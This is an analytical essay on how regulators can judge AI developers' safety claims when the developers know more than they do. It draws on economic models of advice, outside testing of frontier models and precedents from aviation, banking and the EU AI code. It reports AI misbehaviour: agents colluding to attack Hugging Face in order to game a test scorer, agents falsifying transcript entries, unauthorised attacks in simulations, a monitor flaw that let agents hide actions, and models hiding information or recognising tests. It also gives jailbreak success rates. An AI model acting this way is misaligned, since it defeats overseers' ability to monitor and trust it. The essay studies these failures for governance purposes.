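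These benefits depend on the test being independent. Suppose the firm designs the noisy test and builds its own preference into it, so that the results are too lax by 0.2 on average. The official's expected loss is then 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05. She would have done better to let the firm decide openly, because its choice would have had the same bias without the test's random error. A developer could cause this kind of loss by recommending a short written exam and leaving out web search, while the official believes she is checking its claims.

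### Rival advisers

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts looked at a different situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), where advisers can hide evidence but can't fake it. The disclosure principle of Grossman and Milgrom then works if the official is sceptical and knows what the firm wants and what evidence it must have.

Milgrom and Roberts also considered a less shrewd official, who takes each report at face value. A single adviser can easily mislead her, but rivals can protect her provided that, whenever she is about to make a wrong decision, at least one adviser prefers the right one and has the evidence for it. Suppose the true limit is 0.4 and a developer shows her only the results that point to 0.6. An adviser who prefers 0.4 will produce the missing results if it has them. If everyone who has them prefers 0.6, she will not see them.

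Rivalry between advisers matters even when nobody can verify their claims. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps her if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased the same way.

For many AI safety requirements, the advisers with the evidence are developers who would all like a looser limit, so asking five of them instead of one may add little. Academics and campaigners may want a stricter limit, but they rarely have a developer's internal test results.

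Dual_EC shows another way for rivalry to fail. The academic cryptographers wanted a strong generator, had mathematical proof of Dual_EC's defects, and published it. This met Milgrom and Roberts's condition, but the official in their model acts on the evidence she receives, and NIST did not act on the proof.

### Which assumptions fail for AI developers

The calculations above assume that the firm knows t exactly. AI developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are, as OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra showed. Suppose a developer's best estimate of t has a standard error of 0.15. The expected loss from letting it decide is then b² + 0.15², which is 0.025 when b is 0.05, or ten times the earlier figure. The official's own noisy test, which had looked worse than delegating, is now clearly better. Delegation is therefore most attractive for matters that developers understand well,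 such as how their own products work, and least attractive for new dangers.

The official in the model also knows b, which real officials can only estimate. It probably varies between companies, and it may rise suddenly if a competitor is about to release a better AI model. Officials who underestimate b will believe too much of what a company tells them, and if they overestimate it they will reject useful advice.

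Squared error counts a limit that is too strict as equally bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. That may be reasonable for a minor harm, but for a catastrophe most people would accept a lot of unnecessary strictness to avoid a small chance of being too lax. An official who agreed would set each limit below the middle of the range the firm reported. She would also have less reason to delegate the decision to the firm, since its errors all make the limit too lax.

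The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model gives advice only once, whereas a developer will deal with the same officials for years and may want to keep their trust. That should make the developer more honest, provided that the officials eventually find out whether its advice was good. If the advice is about preventing a rare catastrophe, they may not find out for decades. NIST also learned from its experience with the NSA that a good record doesn't prove an adviser is honest.

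Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical official has a different problem, because she has to know what evidence the firm holds. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure can break down when outsiders aren't sure whether a company has any information to disclose. If a developer says nothing about biological risk, it may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. An official who can't tell which is true won't assume the worst, so the developer can gain by keeping quiet or by not running the test at all.

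### How developers differ from the NSA

The NSA hid its interest in Dual_EC. A secret weakness would help the agency intercept communications only as long as users believed the standard was sound. NIST knew about the NSA's two missions in general, but it acted as though the agency had no reason to want this particular generator to be weak. In the terms of the model, NIST treated b, the distance between the adviser's interests and its own, as zero and accepted whatever the adviser proposed. It effectively let the adviser decide without knowing how large that distance was.

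AI developers have mixed interests, most of which are publicly known. A strict requirement can delay a product, raise costs or help a competitor. But a developer doesn't benefit from a disaster the way the NSA could benefit from a broken cipher. If its model helped someone carry out a biological attack, the company could face lawsuits, lost customers and much harsher regulation, and its own employees might be among the victims. It would suffer only part of the harm, though, so it will probably still accept more risk than the public would.

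A developer's interests also vary from one requirement to another. It has good commercial reasons to prevent the theft of its model's parameters, so an official can give its advice on security more weight than its advice on how long the government should test a model before release. NIST could likewise have accepted the NSA's suggestions for making an algorithm stronger and refused any constant whose origin the agency would not explain.

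A developer's bad advice may be harder for outsiders to detect than the NSA's, and in that respect more dangerous. Gjøsteen, Shumow and the others could find the faults in Dual_EC from the published specification alone. If a developer recommends a test that its model passes too easily, the evidence may be in internal results that no outside researcher has seen.

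## What outsiders can find out about a developer's models

Outside researchers could break Rainbow and SIKE because NIST had published everything about both designs. Anyone who wants to check a claim about a closed frontier model needs access to the model, and the developer usually decides how much to give. Some testers can use only the public product, while others work inside the company for months.

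### Levels of access

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Whether the product's safeguards fail, and how the model performs on ordinary tests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Use with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole it | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
| Weights and internal reasoning | How the model changes with further training, and signs of its aims in the reasoning it writes before acting | Whether that reasoning is complete, and how the company uses the model |
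| Staff and records | What happened during training and internal use, and whether staff follow the company's own rules | Anything the company didn't record or doesn't hand over |

When a public chatbot refuses to help a tester with a dangerous experiment, she learns something about its safeguards but doesn't learn whether the model could have helped. If a version without safeguards fails to help, she has some evidence that it couldn't. She would need to test both versions to estimate the danger from the product.

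Outsiders can still learn a good deal through public access. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out an undisclosed dimension of two OpenAI models with less than $20 of queries. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, found weaknesses that developers had missed, without the developers' help. They developed attacks on the safeguards of open-weight models and then tried them on closed ones. The attacks worked for up to 88% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 54% of those to GPT-4, but only 2% of those to Claude 2.

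Later work gives more reason to distrust a designer's own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. These defences came largely from research papers rather than commercial products. Several members of the team also worked for leading developers, so this wasn't purely the work of outsiders.

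### Models that anyone can download

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, CAISI ran them on its own servers and did not need the company's consent. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

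Earlier that month, DeepSeek's researchers had acknowledged in *Nature* that people could jailbreak R1, one of the three models. CAISI added a comparison with rival models and tests of agents.

The 94% figure may matter less than it seems. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is trivial, so a determined attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak. The result for agents is more worrying because it concerns people who use the model innocently.

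CAISI's tasks include analysing global competition, which gave it a reason to want American models to look better, but any well-equipped laboratory could download the same models and contradict its findings. Outsiders can run such checks only after a model is released. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, its system card mentioned no safety tests, and Transformer could not tell whether the company had run any.

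### What government testers found

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes them. CAISI's specialists first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the vulnerabilities, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The team had expertise in both ordinary cybersecurity and AI agents, and it had access to the product before release.

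UK AISI has concentrated on how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests, according to the UK government. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

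Developers knew their safeguards could fail, but they had presumably missed these particular failures. UK AISI worked with them on improvements. The public learned less, because UK AISI described the two models only as "two leading AI systems", so customers can't tell which company's product was easier to attack.

UK AISI also measures models' hacking ability, using 95 short tasks and several simulated networks. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. The results let outsiders compare rival companies' models on the same tasks, which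 is hard to do from the companies' own publications, but they don't show that OpenAI had misjudged its model.

Tests of behaviour have had more troubling results. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI may have known about the problem when it began releasing Astra 25 days earlier, but the public did not.

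Outside testing can also cause harm. In another 2026 exercise, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and some of the agents attacked real targets on the internet. Because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, the programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Most of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI described a separate case in which Irregular, a private testing firm, had meant to isolate its tests from the internet but misconfigured them. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar incidents in their own tests, so they may already have known about this behaviour. A government that wants access to models without safeguards has to show that it can contain those models.

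### Inside OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had much deeper access when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

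The investigators also corrected the first public account. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had received tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Guarding the solutions more closely would not have removed that motive. OpenAI was still investigating too, and might have reached the same conclusion on its own.

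The investigators depended on OpenAI for almost all their evidence. They could not search its systems themselves, and their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a keyword search that OpenAI had designed. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. Because the investigators also had the agents' messages, they could then check for gaps by choosing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The results indicated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the traffic.

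Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

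The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general's claim is an allegation, but a court could order OpenAI to hand over records that METR never saw.

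METR says its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgments during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but a developer that can refuse the next investigation may get a gentler report without asking for one.

### Testing a company's safeguards and arguments

In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several more vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Nobody could have found these flaws by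 using the public products.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on its system. The public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that they would not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

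Outsiders can find faults in a developer's argument as well as in its software. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI systems automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

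Some arguments are hard to judge from the published text alone. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it had an unredacted copy, an internal critique, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, so it could tell whether the redacted passages supported the public argument. But a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could still choose which documents to give them.

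METR has also tried to compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from agents that developers use internally. It documented dozens of incidents, according to The Decoder, but it is hard to know how many the companies would have disclosed on their own.

### Why access may not be enough

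Even government testers usually examine closed models only by voluntary agreement. The first American agreements, in August 2024, covered major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give private assessors access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers of an assessment may therefore not know whether the assessor softened or withheld a bad result. OpenAI has published some information about its confidentiality and publication terms, which helps readers judge what its testers were free to say.

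More access doesn't fully solve the problem of models that recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, gave two models additional training to prevent "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. It also warns that the models may have behaved better because they had become better at recognising tests, in which case the improvement in ordinary use would be smaller. A tester who can read a model's reasoning may notice when it mentions a test, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

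Developers also take a risk by giving outsiders access. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in one of which someone stole a key for using public models. It believes no sensitive information leaked, but a thief who reached unreleased weights through an evaluator could do serious damage. This risk is a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's premises and devices, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide what they conclude.

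### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI replied that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Anthropic said that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

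Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes their assignments and compares them with what Sam Altman had promised.

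| Evaluator and company | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
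| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Evaluate models and test whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with less access and fewer publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against the company | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Covers one run; the scope of a broader assessment awaits agreement |
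| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic largely fits the September promise, despite the exclusions, but OpenAI's arrangements don't. thezvi thinks the four evaluators are good choices but notes that they have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system and can speak to only some of its staff. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the plan as a retreat. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation and knew what outsiders had needed.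 OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the terms may improve.

Outside evaluators may also lack independence from the developer. Anthropic named Accenture, Faculty's parent, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines. METR, by contrast, took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation apart from the credits. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, so it could more easily withstand losing one company's goodwill.

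### Compared with checking a cipher

METR's staff at Anthropic have nothing like a cipher's complete specification. They can't see the model's architecture, and even that would not tell them how the model behaves. Developers could still publish more about their safeguards. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) applied to AI the old rule against relying on secret designs, arguing that secrecy added little because attackers could often build a substitute for a hidden model and practise on it. That was before today's chatbots, and developers can now ban suspicious accounts, so secrecy may help somewhat more than it did then.

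Attacking a safeguard can cost as little as breaking SIKE did, since it may take only an account and a skilled person's time. UK AISI's hours of expert effort are the nearest equivalent to a cryptographer's count of operations, but they are a weaker measure because they depend on who is attacking. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. Investigating how a model behaved inside a company costs far more. The credits METR used at OpenAI were worth about four times what Anthropic spent on model usage to find the attack on HAWK.

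Anyone can still run the program that broke SIKE and recover a key. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek are the closest AI equivalent, because the downloaded weights stay the same. A developer can change a closed model at any time, so a safeguard that failed in one test may work when someone repeats it. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. That was a sensible precaution, but it means other investigators can't rerun the model and would need OpenAI's permission even to read the transcripts.

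Ward Beullens didn't need permission from Rainbow's designers to publish his attack. AI testers have more reason than he did to withhold details, because a working jailbreak could help a criminal the same day, whereas few people relied on Rainbow yet. That justifies withholding the method, but rarely how serious the flaw was or whether anyone has confirmed the repair. METR can publish those two facts about Anthropic's models over the company's objections. Transluce can't publish them about the models OpenAI uses only internally, which other outsiders have the least chance to examine.

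## Cases where public bodies regulated firms that knew more

Outside evaluators usually examine AI models on terms that the developers have accepted, so officials who write requirements will probably know less than the companies for some time. Governments have regulated other industries with the same disadvantage. Boeing knows more about a new airliner than aviation officials do, and a bank knows more about its borrowers than its supervisor does. Dickinson expects such regulators to rely on the industry's experts and write rules that suit the largest companies. Aviation and banking offer some evidence on whether he is right. In 2025, the European Union also completed a set of requirements for AI developers.

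### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on which Amodei modelled his proposed AI regulator, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft design. The law therefore allows it to authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf. The company still pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA.

The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for more than fifty years. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, well-understood work and keep new or critical features for its own engineers. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so the arrangement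 seemed to be working.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

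In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. To decide which tasks to keep, its engineers needed to know which features were new and dangerous, but they didn't know this about MCAS. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tail. Boeing had also given its information in fragments to separate groups at the agency. The panel thought engineers who understood the whole system would probably have demanded a formal study of it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not look at it closely.

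In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew more than the agency did. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of these employees knew about the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Not all of them would have broken a rule by staying silent. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

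Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing disputed part of it, saying it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing provided information, but it found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing system, because they worried that calling it a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. People can still argue about how much Boeing's managers intended, but the three inquiries agree that the FAA didn't understand the software it had certified.

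The agency lacked knowledge, and it also disregarded some that it had. On at least two other safety questions, a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, FAA managers overruled their own engineers' objections to Boeing's design. NIST had made a similar mistake when it kept Dual_EC after outsiders had published its faults.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but restricted it in several ways:

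- The FAA may not delegate its checks on a critical new design feature until it has reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and assign its own specialists to advise them.
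- A manager at a maker of large airliners who interferes with these employees' work can face a civil penalty.

The law also authorised money for more engineers, software experts and specialists in how pilots behave.

The law set up a group of outside experts, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the employees acting for the FAA in a way that made retaliation against them less likely, but that the company could still punish them through pay decisions and layoffs. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. That accident provides little evidence about the new rules on delegation, because the fault was in the aircraft's assembly, not its design.

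### Banks that calculated their own capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors and other lenders lost anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees on minimum capital levels that countries then put into law. Its 1988 rules required capital worth at least 8% of a bank's loans, weighted by a few broad types. A mortgage counted at half its value. Every ordinary company loan counted in full, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to the safest company in the country as to lend the same amount to a struggling one.

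Banks already assessed millions of borrowers individually, which supervisors couldn't do. The Basel II rules of 2004 let large banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital they needed. For each loan, a bank estimated the probability that the borrower would default within a year and, under the advanced version of the rules, the share of the loan it would then lose. The Basel Committee supplied the formula that turned these estimates into a risk weight, and national supervisors had to approve each model. But the bank chose the data and the method, and lower estimates saved it money. Required capital was proportional to the estimated share lost, so a bank that lowered this estimate from 45% to 30% needed a third less capital for the loan.

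Outside analysts began to question whether banks' reported capital ratios were comparable, but they lacked the data to find out. Supervisors checked by asking 32 large banks in 13 jurisdictions to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, other banks and big companies. They did not need to know the true risk of any loan, because the borrowers were identical and any disagreement had to come from the methods that banks used or that their national supervisors allowed.

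The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky they were. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) calculated how these differences would affect a bank with a capital ratio of 10%. The choice of method would have moved the ratio by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks. It could have moved the ratio by up to two points for the most extreme banks, so one might report 8% and another 12% on the same loans. The banks disagreed most about loans to governments, which default so rarely that there is little data on which to base the models.

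This exercise doesn't show that the models were useless. Across a wider group of more than 100 banks, the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit-risk weights to real differences in what the banks had lent, which the rules were meant to capture. In a later exercise on trading positions, the committee found that banks typically disagreed more as the positions became more complex. Comparing banks' models can't reveal an error that they all share.

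A comparison also cannot show whether banks chose low estimates deliberately, but Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found better evidence in German loan records. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), they reported that the models banks used for regulation predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their models indicated.

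### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to let banks keep using their own risk models but to limit how much those models could lower capital requirements. Under its "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total from a standard formula that the Committee wrote.

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion. The standard formula weights these loans at $80 billion, while the bank's own model weights them at $40 billion.

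| Method | Weighted total | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $80 billion | $6.40 billion |
| Bank's own model | $40 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Floor (72.5% of $80 billion) | $58 billion | $4.64 billion |

The bank must use the higher of the model's figure and the floor, so it needs $4.64 billion. If its model had given $65 billion, the floor would have made no difference and the bank would have needed $5.20 billion. A model can reduce the requirement by at most 27.5% from the standard formula's figure.

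The floor works like the arrangement in Crawford and Sobel's model in which the official lets the firm choose any limit up to a maximum. Supervisors can set the floor without knowing the risk of each loan, as long as they have a crude formula that is roughly right on average and some idea of how far off the banks' estimates are likely to be.

A floor also has drawbacks. A bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold more capital than they warrant. Once the floor applies, the bank can also replace safe loans with riskier ones that have the same standard weight without raising its capital requirement, unless its own model's total rises above the floor. The Basel Committee had noted in 2013 that limiting the models would make the rules less sensitive to risk. It also saw some value in banks using different methods, because banks that measured risk the same way might all react to trouble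 the same way.

Supervisors have been slow to apply the floor. The EU set it at 50% in 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5% in 2030, seventeen years after the comparison of the 32 banks.

### The EU's code of practice for AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail about how. A code of practice completed in July 2025 fills in much of that detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers either way, and those that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. The code's chapter on safety and security covers between five and fifteen companies worldwide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

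The European Commission appointed independent experts, mostly academics, to chair four working groups and draft the code. It didn't ask companies to write it, as standards bodies do, or have its own staff write it. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records that about 1,000 people and organisations took part and that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone.

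Developers could comment like everyone else, but they also met the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round. The European Commission justified the workshops by calling developers the code's "main addressees", and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

The chairs published three drafts before the final version.

| Version | Date | Risks that every covered developer had to assess | Form of the safety rules |
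|---|---|---|---|
| First and second drafts | November and December 2024 | Included large-scale discrimination, as well as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | The second draft added performance indicators to many measures |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Discrimination moved to a list of further risks to consider | 16 commitments, without the indicators |
| Final code | July 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control; developers must also look for other risks, including to fundamental rights | 10 commitments |

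In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs said they had mainly clarified the text, added detail and refined how far duties should vary with a company's circumstances. Drafters can combine two commitments without dropping either, so the fall from 16 commitments to 10 doesn't by itself mean the code became weaker. Moving discrimination changed the substance, because a developer could now conclude that its model posed no such systemic risk and skip the full assessment.

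Participants disagreed about who was responsible for changes like this one. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, argued in April 2025 that the separate workshops had given developers privileged access and helped them weaken the code. They complained that other participants mostly had to submit questions through an online tool and vote on which should be answered. But the European Commission said participants in those meetings could speak, question the chairs and respond to polls. Executives at Google and Meta publicly complained that the drafts went too far, and the US government also objected to the code.

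The change on discrimination fits the campaigners' account, but the drafts don't show the reason for it, and a legal explanation is also plausible. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler software can also discriminate, so a careful drafter might have moved that risk without any pressure from a company.

The list of signatories doesn't settle the question either. By 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal is some evidence that developers didn't get everything they wanted. But most of its rivals signed, perhaps because much of the safety chapter resembled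 policies that several of them had already published.

Independent chairs wrote the code, but it leaves the most important decision to the companies. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, much as under California's SB 53. The developer must then send its safety framework and a report on each new model to the EU AI Office. It must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one.

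Nobody can yet say how well this works, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only recently and can't use them on older models until August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The academics who drafted the code have finished, so the office now depends on its own staff and any experts it hires to judge whether a company's idea of acceptable risk is reasonable.

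### Which protections recur

Three cases can't prove much, and these three are not a fair sample. The 737 MAX is famous because it crashed, and many aircraft certified under similar arrangements have flown safely for decades. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found that none was a perfect match. Aviation and banking are imperfect matches too, because planes crash and borrowers default often enough for officials to learn from their mistakes, while a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

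Still, regulators used some of the same protections in more than one case.

| Protection | Aviation | Banking | EU code | What the public body must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the regulator | Safety-critical information, with stronger duties since 2020 | Models and data, for approval | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | What to ask for, and how to tell when an answer is incomplete |
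| Limits on what the firm decides | FAA must first validate assumptions about pilots for critical new features | Output floor | None on how much risk is acceptable | How to recognise a critical feature, or how to write a roughly accurate formula |
| Checks by people with some independence | Employees whom the FAA approves and the law protects | National supervisors | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Whether those people are competent and free to report bad news |
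| Comparison between firms | Not a main part of certification | The same hypothetical loans for every bank | Not required | How to design a fair comparison and question the outliers |

Officials can use some of these protections without matching the firm's expertise. A lawyer can write a duty to disclose, or a ban on punishing employees who report problems. The output floor needs more knowledge, but the Basel Committee could base its standard formula on a long record of how often different types of borrower default. No comparable record exists for AI models, so a regulator would have to base a similar floor on something it can measure, such as performance on a test the developer didn't choose.

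Comparing firms also takes less expertise than the firms have. The supervisors gave all 32 banks the same problem to solve and then visited 12 of them to ask about their answers, without building a better credit model than the banks had. AI testers could similarly set several developers the same task, such as estimating how much a given model would help an amateur. There are far fewer leading developers than banks, though, and if they all left out web search, their answers might agree and still be too optimistic.

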